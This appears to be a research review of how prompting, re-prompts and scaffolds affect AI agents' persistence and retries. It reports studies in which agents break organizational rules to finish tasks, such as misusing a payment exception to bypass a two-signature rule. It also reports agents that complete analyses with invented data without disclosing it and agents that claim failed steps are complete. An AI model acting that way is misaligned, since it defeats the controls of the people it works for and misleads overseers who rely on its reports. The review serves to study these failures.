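The tasks are office work in seven simulated organizations. In each of the 97 scenarios, the agent can fully meet the goal only by breaking a rule. In one, it has to pay out a research grant, but the payment needs two signatures and has only one. The people who could sign are away, and the agent can't contact them. The payment tool offers an exception option, but the written procedure reserves it for re-sending payments that a bank has returned. The agent can break the rule and finish, but the correct outcome is for it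 to do part of the work, stop and report.

Each scenario comes in three versions: the rule appears in an internal document, the user states it in the request, or there is no rule. Each scenario also has two variants with different names and amounts, which gives 194 tasks per version. Every model attempted each task that had a rule twice, once without the additions and once with them, which produced matched pairs. Including the no-rule tasks and one further control, there were 1,164 runs per model and 13,968 in all. A program scored violations by checking the tool logs and the final state of the server for changes to whatever the rule protected.

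### More work and more broken rules

The additions raised the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41, which is the study's most direct evidence about persistence. The median number of model calls also rose, from 18 to 40, but part of that increase is automatic. An agent that keeps the rule never meets the goal, so it receives all six re-prompts and has to answer each one. It can answer without using a tool, by reporting again that it has stopped.

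A count of tool calls doesn't show whether an agent repeated the same method or switched to another. Lee and colleagues had another language model classify 178 violations, all from pairs in which only the run with the additions broke the rule. In 52, the agent found the normal route blocked and switched to an exception route. In 14, it sent something again after a rejection. These figures cover only runs that ended in a violation, so they can't show how often agents in general repeated or switched.

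Violations rose as well:

| Where the agent finds the rule | Violations without the additions | Violations with the additions |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The rate went up in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position, and in 14 of them the change was significant at the 5% level.

The additions led to more of these violations, but violations don't measure persistence. An agent could spend an hour looking for a legitimate way to get the second signature, then report failure without breaking a rule. Another could break the rule on its first attempt, before any setback. In individual models, a large increase in tool calls did not always come with a large increase in violations. GLM 5.3's median tool calls more than doubled, from 30 to 65, but it broke document rules in only two of 194 runs with the additions, compared with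 one without them. The median for gpt-oss-120b rose only from 14 to 23, while its rate of document-rule violations rose from 64.9% to 89.7%.

The re-prompt tells the agent to re-read the user's request, which in the document version doesn't mention the rule. Some of the added violations may therefore come from drawing the agent's attention back to the goal, rather than from the agent working longer.

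Lee and colleagues ran the no-rule tasks only without the additions, so those runs don't show whether the additions also help agents finish legitimate work.

### Which addition made the difference

Lee and colleagues tested the three additions together and used two methods to separate their effects. They first looked at when the violations happened. In 439 pairs, only the run with the additions broke the rule. In 219 of these pairs, the violation came before any re-prompt, when only the opening instructions (the system prompt and the added sentence) could have had an effect. They concluded that re-prompts account for at most half of the added violations.

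That conclusion omits the pairs in which only the run without the additions broke the rule. The published rates imply that there were 83 of these, so the net increase was $439 - 83 = 356$ violations. Each task ran once per condition, so chance alone would make some pairs differ in each direction.

The same counts can be used to divide that net increase. Up to its first stop, a run with all three additions is the same as a run with the opening instructions alone. Let $E$ be the number of runs with the additions that broke the rule before any re-prompt, $L$ the number that broke it after one, and $N$ the number of violations without the additions. Then

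$$\underbrace{(E - N)}_{\text{opening instructions}} + \underbrace{L}_{\text{re-prompts}} = 356$$

Suppose that both runs broke the rule in $B$ pairs, and that in $b$ of these the run with the additions did so only after a re-prompt. Then $E = 219 + B - b$ and $N = 83 + B$, which gives

$$E - N = 136 - b, \qquad L = 220 + b$$

Since $b$ can't be negative, the opening instructions account for at most 136 of the 356 added violations (38%), and violations after a re-prompt make up at least 62%. So the re-prompts probably mattered more than Lee and colleagues concluded, at least for agents that had already read the opening instructions.

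*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), another study by the same team, supports the same conclusion. It kept the system prompt's completion instructions in both conditions and tested only the added sentence and the re-prompts. On ten hard optimization problems, these additions raised the average number of tool calls per episode from 12.8 to 32.5. Solution quality was 0.628 without the additions, 0.650 with the sentence but before any re-prompt, and 0.780 after six re-prompts, so most of the gain came after the re-prompts began. However, the score counts the best valid solution found so far, so extra turns can raise it but never lower it.

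That study also explains why the researchers did not remove Hermes Agent's completion instructions. The switch that turns them off also removes advice such as checking a result before finalizing it, and an agent without that advice might do worse because it is less competent rather than less persistent. With the instructions alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna broke no rules in 48 episodes on three tasks like those in Unfinished-Bench. When the researchers added the sentence and re-prompts, it broke a rule in 27.1% of episodes.

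### The marker-only control

A re-prompt gives the agent another turn and instructions for using it. To separate the effects of the two, Lee and colleagues ran a control in which the scaffold responded to each stop with only the marker line. This control also left out the opening instructions.

Violations differed significantly between the control and the runs without additions in only one of 24 combinations, a rise of 12.4 points for gpt-oss-120b on document rules ($p = 0.012$). If the 24 tests were independent, at least one result that extreme would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. With 97 pairs per combination, the lack of significance in the others is weak evidence that the control had little effect, but the averages also suggest this. Across the 12 models, the marker alone raised violations of document rules by about 1 point, compared with about 11 for the full set of additions.

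The activity counts are more relevant to persistence. With the marker alone, the median number of model calls per run rose from 18 to 25, but the median number of tool calls rose only from 22 to 24. Most agents seem to have used the extra turns to stop again. Calling these agents again was therefore not enough to keep them working, and most of the effect came from the instruction to continue.

What the control can't show is whether an extra turn would matter more to an agent that had already read an instruction not to stop. That would be an interaction between components. Separating all three additions takes four kinds of opening text and three responses to a stop, or 12 cells:

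| Opening text | Episode ends at the first stop | Marker line only | Marker line and instruction to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither instruction | Run | Run | Missing |
| System-prompt instructions | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Added sentence | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Both | Contained in the full condition | Missing | Run |

Filling the first column would take few new runs, because researchers can cut any run with re-prompts at the agent's first stop. Filling the rest would take six more conditions, or about 28,000 runs at the scale of the main comparison, which is twice as many as in the whole study. If researchers could run only two of these conditions, the most useful would be the instruction to continue without either opening instruction, and the marker alone with both opening instructions.

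The bundle also varied between models. Hermes Agent adjusts its system prompt to the model family, so the Gemma 4 models received three completion instructions and Muse Glimmer 30B only one. This may explain some of the differences between models. All the results come from open models in one scaffold, with a single run of each model, task and condition. None of the models was trained specifically for long runs, and a model that was might persist without any prompting. CyberScoop reports that an internal OpenAI model of this kind, "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work", was the main driver of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. Removing re-prompts could affect such a model much less, but only comparing models with different training can settle whether it does.

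The content of a message can also reduce persistence. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee and colleagues kept the added sentence and re-prompts and had a scripted user speak whenever the agent finished a step or tried to stop. Three open models broke the rule in 65.3% of episodes when the user expressed trust and told the agent to carry on, but in 41.7% when the user asked whether the agent was confident in its last action, and why. The lower rate is close to the models' 38.9% without the added sentence and re-prompts.

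### Completion without the pressure to complete

In other experiments, agents kept going after researchers removed the pressure to continue. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, scientific tasks whose data files were empty or badly incomplete, so the only honest response was to report that the analysis was impossible. In one condition, the system prompt forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. The other condition removed those instructions.

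| Outcome in 63 runs per condition | With the instructions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Completed with invented data | 36 (57.1%) | 35 (55.6%) |
| Fabrication not disclosed | 13 (20.6%) | 2 (3.2%) |

Yang and colleagues infer that the instructions affect whether a model discloses that it invented data, but not whether it invents data. This assumes the undisclosed cases are a subset of the completed ones. If they are a separate category, the total fell from 49 runs to 37, and removing the instructions did reduce completion. Under either reading, many runs still ended in an invented analysis, which Yang and colleagues attribute to a bias toward completion in the models. That may be right, but the task still asked for a finished report, and the scaffold still called the model until it declared the task done or formally quit.

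Stopping is always correct in these tasks, so an intervention that made agents quit everything would look like an improvement. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using paired versions of a task. Its agents analyze industrial data in stages, and a check at each stage determines whether the planned next analysis is valid. The paired versions differ only in their data, so that going ahead is correct in one and not the other.

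By default, the instructions didn't mention stopping. Peng and colleagues added a statement that justified stopping counts as completion and that invalid continuation earns no credit. GPT-6 Astra then stopped more often, which raised its correct decisions after failed checks from 23% to 79% but lowered those after passed checks from 82% to 67%. DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed at 23% after failed checks. In a follow-up experiment, a plain statement of the statistical rules raised DeepSeek's correct decisions after failed checks to 44%, from 19% with the permission to stop, and hardly changed its decisions after passed checks. DeepSeek may therefore have continued more because it didn't apply the rules than because of pressure to finish.

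An instruction to stop can lead to more work if the scaffold restarts the agent. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) told OpenAI's Codex either to continue until it had completed the task or to stop and report whenever it was unsure how to proceed. Either way, nobody answered the agent's reports, and a script restarted the same conversation after each stop and reminded the agent of its goal. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive visual puzzles, the instruction to stop and report raised average scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points and token cost by 2% to 52% across four configurations of model and reasoning effort. Without the script, the same instruction would presumably have ended many of these episodes early. Rodionov measured scores and cost, not persistence, and some of the extra cost may reflect success, since an agent that solves a level has another one to attempt.

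### Recovery built into the scaffold

A scaffold can also produce persistence by choosing the agent's next action after a failure. Wei, Fang and colleagues built such a scaffold for agents that do household tasks in two simulators, ProcTHOR and BEHAVIOR (*Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2 over Full Task Execution*, 2026). The model chooses a skill, such as picking up a mug, and a separate program carries it out. In some tasks the researchers make the skill fail, so that the mug slips from the agent's grasp or a drawer opens only partway.

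The recovery component has the model check images from before and after each action against the effect it expected. If the action failed, the scaffold records the problem and can require another look, a new approach or a retry before the model is free to choose again. By default, it allows two rounds of retries. A second component, deadlock control, limits repetition. For example, after two searches for the same object, it rejects a third and can restrict the available tools, which pushes the agent to move closer or act.

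Wei and colleagues removed each component separately, using Qwen3.8-27B throughout:

| Version | Recovery tasks, ProcTHOR | Recovery tasks, BEHAVIOR | All tasks, ProcTHOR | All tasks, BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 39.2% | 65.4% | 32.2% | 43.3% |
| Without recovery | 27.7% | 21.5% | 30.4% | 30.0% |
| Without deadlock control | 23.9% | 38.5% | 20.4% | 25.7% |
| Model run directly | 26.2% | 20.8% | 21.1% | 14.8% |

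All figures are success rates. Removing recovery from the scaffold lowered success on the recovery tasks almost to the level of the model run directly, while success on routine tasks rose slightly. The same model therefore recovered much more often when the scaffold organized the recovery.

The removal doesn't isolate retrying, however, because it also took away the check on whether an action had worked. An agent that doesn't notice the mug has slipped has no reason to pick it up again. To test retrying separately, researchers could keep the check and its report and remove only the scaffold's requirement that the model respond. They would then record whether the model ended the episode, repeated the failed action or tried something else.

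Removing deadlock control, the component that made agents switch to a different action, lowered success on every group of tasks. Wei and colleagues found that the agents kept working, but spent long stretches exploring and checking without handling any objects.

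## Limiting retries and comparing them with fresh attempts

Many scaffolds limit how many times an agent may retry. The household-task scaffold that Wei and colleagues built, for example, allows two rounds of retries by default. Lowering the cap shows how much of an agent's success depends on later attempts, but it also cuts off the persistence that researchers want to measure. Even without a cap, an agent that succeeds on its tenth attempt may have succeeded only because it had ten chances.

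### What a retry cap does to the measurement

Suppose every attempt at a task fails, and an agent continues after each failure with probability $q$. It makes $1/(1-q)$ attempts on average before it quits, so an agent with $q = 0.90$ averages 10 attempts and one with $q = 0.99$ averages 100.

If the scaffold allows only three retries, the first agent uses all three in $0.90^3$, or 73%, of its runs, and the second in $0.99^3$, or 97%. Researchers who count the capped runs as finished will find averages of 3.4 and 3.9 attempts, so a tenfold difference shrinks to about 15%.

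Runs that reach the cap are censored, which means that researchers know only that the agent would have lasted at least that long. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study, and their solution works for agents too. Let $N$ be the number of retries an agent would make without a cap. The survival curve $S(k)$ is the probability that it makes at least $k$ retries. The hazard $h(k)$ is the chance that it stops after its $k$-th failure, given that it continued after all the earlier ones:

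$$h(k) = P(N = k-1 \mid N \ge k-1), \qquad S(k) = P(N \ge k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \bigl(1 - h(j)\bigr)$$

To estimate the hazard, researchers divide the number of runs that stopped after the $k$-th failure by the number that reached that failure. In 1,000 runs of the first agent, we would expect 100 to stop after the first failure, 90 of the remaining 900 after the second, and 81 of the remaining 810 after the third. Each estimate is 10%, while the second agent's estimates are all about 1%, so the difference between the agents is visible again despite the cap. The agents' behavior after the third retry is still unknown, and the averages of 10 and 100 attempts are right only if the chance of stopping stays constant.

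An agent's chance of stopping doesn't always stay constant from step to step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) gave eight models, most of them several generations old, 20 chances to take a small reward instead of waiting for a larger one. The chance of stopping was nearly flat for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended to stop early, and Llama 3.1 8B had a second peak late in the episode, which a low cap would have missed. The agents met no setback, so the experiment measured waiting rather than persistence, but the same kind of curve would work for retries. The study also shows how censoring affects averages. Its reported median of 17 steps can't be the median for all runs, because more than 80% of them were still waiting at step 20.

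### Runs end for different reasons

A cap also affects some models more than others. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test of agents that use a chemistry simulator, Claude Opus and Sonnet agents reached the 24-step limit on 62% to 68% of the questions they got wrong, compared with at most 10% for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The limit therefore hides how long the agent would have continued in most of the failed Claude runs, but in few of the failed GPT runs.

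A cap on model calls can also end attempts that would have succeeded. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) gave two models five attempts each at seven bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library, with up to 30 model calls per attempt. GPT-5.6 Luna fixed the bug in 29 of 35 attempts, always by call 16. DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed it in 24, but at least 14 of those fixes came after call 16. A limit of 16 calls would have widened the gap between the models from five successes to at least 19.

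Raising the limit doesn't always reveal more persistence. Jain and Vedam doubled it to 60 calls on four tasks that Luna had never solved. In 20 attempts, Luna solved one task, at call 17. The scaffold ended 17 of the attempts after three invalid tool responses in a row, before the agent had quit or reached the cap. Jain and Vedam therefore recorded success, termination for invalid responses and censoring as separate outcomes. A study of persistence needs a fourth category for agents that quit.

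Even an agent that stops voluntarily may not have decided to give up. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) found that in 52% of failed steps in long coding projects, the agent reported the step as complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement. Many of these agents had seen evidence of the defect and explained it away. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished may work for just as long as any other when it recognizes a failure.

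Using tasks that can't be solved avoids some of these problems, because every run then ends when the agent stops or reaches a limit. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave agents database questions but only functions that could not answer them. Llama 3.3 often gave up before its turns ran out, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept going. Both models are now old, but the design would work just as well with current ones.

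Researchers also have to separate the scaffold's retries from the model's. *PAST-Bench* (2026) compared several scaffolds using the same model, and their rules allowed from zero to three retries of a failed model call. Scaffolds can also repeat actions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) added automatic retries to a coding agent, limited to certain queries and to three attempts in total, and found no significant change in success in any of six conditions. In one condition, 101 runs received these retries, and no operation succeeded afterward in any of them. Someone reading the logs could easily have attributed the repeats to the model instead of the scaffold.

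### Success from repeated chances

When an agent succeeds after many failures, it's natural to think that it learned something from them. But if each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$P_K = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.10$, this comes to 65% for ten attempts and 88% for twenty. An agent that forgot everything between attempts would succeed at these rates, so eventual success is not evidence that the agent changed its approach.

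Real agents usually do worse than the formula predicts, because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half, its success rate is 50% however often it tries, but the formula with $p = 0.50$ predicts 97% after five attempts. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) cites figures for USEagent, a software agent that solved 33.2% of its tasks in one attempt and 49.5% within five fresh attempts, compared with the 86.7% that the formula predicts for five.

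### A model of retries with the failed attempt in context

Yang studies retries made while the failed attempt is still in the model's context. Yang models a task as $T$ steps that must all succeed. Each step fails with probability $\varepsilon_0$ on the first attempt and with a higher probability $\varepsilon_1$ on every later one, because the earlier failure contaminates the context. A whole attempt therefore succeeds with probability $p_0 = (1-\varepsilon_0)^T$ the first time and $p_1 = (1-\varepsilon_1)^T$ on each retry, with $p_1 < p_0$.

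All $K$ attempts fail only if the first fails and then each of the other $K-1$ fails, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P_K = 1 - (1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$$

Yang applies this formula to a coding agent made by the company Verdent, which solved 76.1% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and 81.2% within three. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues. With $p_0 = 0.761$, $p_1 = 0.113$ and $K = 3$, the two predictions are

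$$\text{independent attempts: } 1 - 0.239^3 = 98.6\%, \qquad \text{contaminated retries: } 1 - 0.239 \times 0.887^2 = 81.2\%$$

The second prediction had to match the observed rate because Yang calculated $p_1$, the formula's only free parameter, from the 81.2%. The match therefore doesn't test the model.

Differences in task difficulty explain the same data just as well. If Verdent's agent could solve 81.2% of the tasks, each with probability 0.937 on every attempt, and could never solve the rest, it would also score 76.1% after one attempt and 81.2% after three, without any contamination. Yang accepts that difficulty explains USEagent's 37-point shortfall, but attributes Verdent's 17-point shortfall to contamination. It isn't clear that Verdent's agent had its failed attempts in context, because Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* defines the 81.2% as the share of issues resolved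 "within up to three attempts", which would cover fresh attempts too.

The derivation of the success formula is correct, but some of the later proofs contain errors. One result is that clearing the context before each retry always beats keeping it, provided that contamination lowers the chance of success. The difference between the two success rates is

$$P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{contaminated}} = (1-p_0)\bigl[(1-p_1)^{K-1} - (1-p_0)^{K-1}\bigr]$$

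Since $p_1 < p_0$, we have $1-p_1 > 1-p_0$, so the bracket is positive for $K \ge 2$ and clean attempts do better. The printed proof has $p_1 > p_0$, which makes the difference negative, but its conclusion is correct.

A similar reversed inequality in another proof has a more serious effect. Yang gives a lower bound on the number of extra attempts that contamination makes necessary and states that this bound is always positive. With the inequality corrected, the bound is always negative (about −11 for the Verdent figures). It therefore gives no information, because the number of extra attempts can't be negative. The formula for the best task length also has a sign error, and the length it gives minimizes Yang's approximation of success instead of maximizing it.

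### Retries that see the failure, compared with fresh ones

A direct test is to give the same model a second attempt with and without the record of its first. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran this test with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. After a failed attempt, the scaffold restored the code to its original state and started a second attempt. In the feedback condition, the model received the original issue, its failed patch (the code changes it had submitted) and the test output. In the resampling condition, it received only the issue. Each attempt allowed up to 100 interactions with the tools.

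They tested the model before further training and after two kinds of reinforcement learning. The first was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several attempts at the same task, here eight, and compares each with the others. Training made an attempt's choices more likely if it scored above the average of the other seven, and less likely if it scored below. If two attempts succeeded, for example, each success scored 1 against an average of 1/7, and each failure scored 0 against an average of 2/7.

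The second method, FC-SWE, also trained the model to recover from failed attempts. Whenever a training attempt failed, the scaffold gave the model the failed patch and test output, ran another attempt, and added the new attempt to the comparison group. Each attempt kept its own score, so a successful second attempt did not raise the score of the failed first one.

| Version of the model | Success on first attempt | Success on second attempt, with feedback | Success on second attempt, resampled |
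|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 27.9% | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| After GRPO | 38.9% | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| After FC-SWE | 41.7% | 19.0% | 17.0% |

The second-attempt rates cover only tasks where the first attempt failed. Seeing the failure seems to have hurt the first two versions and helped the one trained on failures. If so, the effect of the history depends on the model's weights. The evidence is moderate. Liufu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but each rate is based on roughly 900 to 1,100 first failures. If those runs were independent, each gap between feedback and resampling would be only 1.1 to 1.7 standard errors. That gap differs by 4.9 points between GRPO and FC-SWE, which would be about 1.9 standard errors.

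The table also helps separate difficulty from contamination. Before further training, the model succeeded on 27.9% of first attempts but 13.7% of resampled second attempts. Both kinds of attempt used the same weights and the same kind of context, so most of that 14-point drop must be because the tasks left over after the first attempt were harder. Adding the failure to the context lowered the rate by only 2 more points, to 11.6%. Under Yang's model, the whole drop from 27.9% to 11.6% would count as contamination.

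Liufu and colleagues also let the scaffold continue for up to 11 attempts, always with feedback from the latest failure. That makes a better test of Yang's formula, because we can set its two probabilities from the first two attempts and then predict the rest. For the model before further training, the figures are as follows:

| Attempts allowed | Independence formula | Yang's formula | Tasks actually solved |
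|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 36% (fitted) | 36% |
| 3 | 63% | 44% | 43% |
| 5 | 81% | 56% | 51% |
| 11 | 97% | 79% | 61% |

Yang's formula is much more accurate than assuming independent attempts, but it still overestimates success by 18 percentage points at 11 attempts. It assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, whereas the observed chance fell from 12% on the second attempt to 9% on the fourth and about 1% on the eleventh. We would expect this decline if the easier tasks are solved first, leaving harder ones for later attempts. Even so, retrying more than doubled the share of tasks solved, from 28% to 61%.

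### Which part of the failure helps

The feedback contains two things, the failed patch and the test output. To separate them, Liufu and colleagues kept the FC-SWE version of the model and varied what its second attempt could see:

| Shown to the second attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Issue only | 17.0% |
| Issue and failed patch | 15.7% |
| Issue, failed patch and test output | 19.0% |
| Issue and test output | 20.4% |

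The model did best when it saw the test output without its own patch. The gaps are small, but the benefit seems to come from the test output, while the failed patch seems to add nothing and may do harm. Test output can help even if the model learns nothing from its own mistake, because it shows what the tests require. As another control, Liufu and colleagues paired attempts with feedback from a different failed attempt at the same task. They call the result inconclusive because two wrong patches often fail the same tests.

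They also used an ablation to test whether the model had learned from seeing failures in training or just from making second attempts. One version made second attempts in training but was shown only the issue. When tested with full feedback, it succeeded on 12.6% of second attempts, compared with 19.0% for the version trained with failures in context. It did nearly as well on first attempts, at 40.4% against 41.7%. The 6.4-point gap on second attempts is hard to explain as sampling error, so training on failures probably taught the model to use them, but each figure comes from a single training run. Recovery also varied between checkpoints of the FC-SWE run, from 20.4% at step 67 to 15.7% at step 84, although each of these figures uses only one random seed.

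The experiment compares how well each version used a retry it was given. None of these rates measures persistence, because the scaffold started every new attempt and the model never chose whether to try again or give up. One published example shows a model repeating itself and another changing course. On a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, the GRPO version submitted the same rejected patch again, while the FC-SWE version removed a warning that had made the tests fail, and passed. Liufu and colleagues selected that example, so it doesn't show how common either response was. Counting identical resubmissions would show how often models repeated themselves, and should be easy with the saved patches. Finding out why a model repeats a failure it can see requires looking at individual model calls.

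### When repeating the action is right

A failed patch is usually wrong, so submitting it again is a mistake. In ScrambleToolBench, by contrast, a random timeout indicated that the call was valid, because a call with the wrong arguments returned a different error. At the timeout rate of 15%, repeating the call would work 85% of the time, and at least one of two repeats would work with probability $1 - 0.15^2$, or about 98%. This formula is exact because the experimenters designed the environment so that timeouts were independent. Timed-out calls also did not count against the agent's action budget.

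Toh and colleagues recorded whether agents repeated a timed-out call at once and whether they ever repeated it:

| Model | Repeated at once | Repeated eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.8% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 17.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 18.7% |

The tasks and failure rate were the same for every model, so the models differ in how they respond to a timeout. Toh and colleagues interpret high rates of repeated calls as correct reasoning about the cause of the failure, and low rates in smaller models as a tendency to abandon correct guesses. The explanation for low rates doesn't fit every model, since Gemini 3.5 Flash rarely repeated a call but still completed 85% of its episodes in this condition.

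A retry can also be a way to find out why an action failed. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a failure is temporary, in which case a retry will fail 15% of the time, and a 40% chance that it is permanent. If the retry fails, the probability that the problem is temporary falls to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.15}{0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4} = 18\%$$

A second failed retry lowers it to 3%. If retries take little time or compute, the agent should repeat the action once or twice and then try something else. A cap of one or two retries would therefore hide the difference between a stubborn agent and a sensible one, which would appear only after that point.

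A high retry rate alone doesn't show that an agent reasons this way, because an agent that repeats every failed call would also score well when all the failures are random. In another condition, Toh and colleagues kept the timeouts but also swapped tool names between tasks and set time limits on some tasks, which made failures harder to interpret. GPT-5.4's eventual retry rate fell from 58.6% to 43.6%. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 78.7% to 88.8%, and the model also made 5.3 calls per task to tool names whose function had changed, up from 2.3 when only the names were swapped. Retry rates fell for eight of the 15 models, which Toh and colleagues describe as most of them, and rose for the other seven.

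Researchers could tell inference from habit by giving one model both temporary and permanent failures and comparing how often it repeats the action after each. *Hell or High Water* tests permanent failures. In its main test, Wang and colleagues disabled a function the agent needed and returned a message telling it to try a different one. Every question still had another solution. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o. An agent could fail because it repeated the disabled call, gave up, or looked for an alternative and didn't find one, so accuracy alone doesn't measure repetition. For both models, more than half of the failures occurred because the right function never appeared in the agent's search results, so at least some of these agents were probably trying to switch.

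## Scoring a single model call after a recorded failure

An agent that resubmits a rejected patch may do so because the patch is in its context, because it misreads the error message, or because the patch was already its best idea. Experiments on whole attempts rarely separate these explanations, since every action changes what the model sees next. A simpler design examines one decision point without running the agent any further. Researchers write several versions of the context that differ in a single respect, then compute how likely the model is to write a particular action in each.

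### The corrective gain

Esmail Gumaan applied this design to small models in *Feedback That Backfires*. Each measurement has four steps:

1. Take a task and some steps that an agent has already completed. Together with the instructions, they form the context $C$.
2. Choose a wrong action, $a^\times$. Gumaan made each one by altering the correct action in a fixed way, such as leaving out a required argument or writing `find_contacts` instead of `find_contact`.
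3. Compute the log probability of $a^\times$ in that context. The model generates nothing, so there is no sampling noise.
4. Append the action and its error message, $o^\times$, as an ordinary scaffold would, and compute the log probability of the same action again.

The corrective gain is the difference between the two, with $\oplus$ meaning "followed by":

$$G = \log \pi_\theta(a^\times \mid C) - \log \pi_\theta(a^\times \mid C \oplus (a^\times, o^\times))$$

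The gain is positive if the record of the failure made the action less likely, as a scaffold's designer would hope, and negative if the record made it more likely.

The record contains both the failed call and the news that it failed. To separate them, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral observation, $o^\varnothing$, which acknowledges the call without reporting how it went. This splits the effect into a copy term and a meaning term:

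$$-G = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^\times \mid C \oplus (a^\times, o^\varnothing))}{\pi_\theta(a^\times \mid C)}}_{\text{copy}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^\times \mid C \oplus (a^\times, o^\times))}{\pi_\theta(a^\times \mid C \oplus (a^\times, o^\varnothing))}}_{\text{meaning}}$$

For SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest model in the study, $G$ averaged −13.91 on tool calls, with a copy term of 11.67 and a meaning term of 2.24. The logarithms are natural, so the record multiplied the probability of the failed call by $e^{13.91}$, or about 1.1 million. Having the call in the context multiplied it by about 117,000. Changing the neutral message to an error message multiplied it by another 9.4, perhaps because the error message repeats the tool's name and the faulty argument.

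The sizes of the copy and meaning terms depend on which message is used as the neutral reference, so Gumaan also tried an observation reporting that the call had succeeded. With that reference, the copy term is 12.92 and the meaning term is 0.99. This model was slightly more likely to repeat a call after reading that it had failed than after reading that it had worked.

### Results for six small models

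The main test used six instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. Every model had a negative gain:

| Model | Corrective gain | Repeat probability before | Repeat probability after | Exact greedy repeats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.92 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.62 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
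| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.91 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.50 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.41 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.91 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |
| Average | −17.38 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 19% |

The repeat probability compares only four candidates: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. It excludes everything else the model might write, so 0.54 isn't the probability that an agent would repeat the failed call. The last column is a closer measure of that. It gives the share of cases in which greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, would reproduce the failed call exactly. Before the failure, that share was zero for every model.

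The average of 19% comes almost entirely from the three SmolLM2 models. Qwen3-0.6B has the second most negative gain in the table but would never have repeated the call under greedy decoding, so the gain is a poor predictor of what an agent will do.

On average, the copy term made up 83% of the effect. Copying also raised the log-probability of the correct call by 4.3 nats (units of natural logarithm), because the correct call shares most of its wording with the failed one. But it raised the log-probability of the failed call by about 13 nats more.

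Gumaan found a similar pattern when three of the models repaired short Python programs and read the interpreter's error messages. The meaning term there was slightly negative, so the errors discouraged repetition a little. In both settings the gain was close to −1 nat per token of the action. Gumaan considers this match the best evidence that the effect comes from how scaffolds assemble transcripts, although the gain for individual models on tool calls ranged from −0.71 to −1.47.

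### Mistakes the models would not have made

The choice of mistakes limits what these numbers say about real agents. A log probability can't exceed zero, so the gain has a lower bound:

$$G \ge \log \pi_\theta(a^\times \mid C)$$

If a model initially had a 50% chance of making a mistake, the gain for that mistake can't be below −0.69. So an average gain of −13.91 is possible only if the model initially gave the prescribed mistakes a typical probability below one in a million.

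The experiment shows that copying can turn a very unlikely action into one the model might well choose, but not that an agent becomes more likely to repeat its own mistakes when the scaffold records them. A working agent chose the actions that failed, and under greedy decoding each was already the model's top-ranked output, so recording the failure can't raise that action's probability much and could easily lower it.

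Gumaan prescribed the mistakes because larger models make rarer and harder errors, so a comparison of sizes would otherwise use different items for each model. That choice may have a considerable drawback. *Experience Rot* (2026) compared histories written by experimenters with histories that agents produced themselves, in tasks where the earlier experience was out of date. Agents succeeded in 88% of runs when the written history included a step that checked the result, but in 46% after doing the earlier task themselves. Those histories recorded successful work, not failures, but they show how much a prescribed history can change the outcome.

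### Changing the record

Gumaan then rewrote the record in various ways and scored the same failed calls again. The table gives the average change for SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, relative to the standard record:

| Change to the record | Change in log probability of a repeat |
|---|---|
| Shorten the error message | −0.28 |
| Expand the error message and add a hint | −0.20 |
| Add an instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.07 |
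| Move the failure before the successful steps | −0.88 |
| Record the same failure three times | +4.03 |
| Replace the call with a description of the failure | −16.37 |
| Replace the call with a bare notice that an attempt failed | −18.62 |

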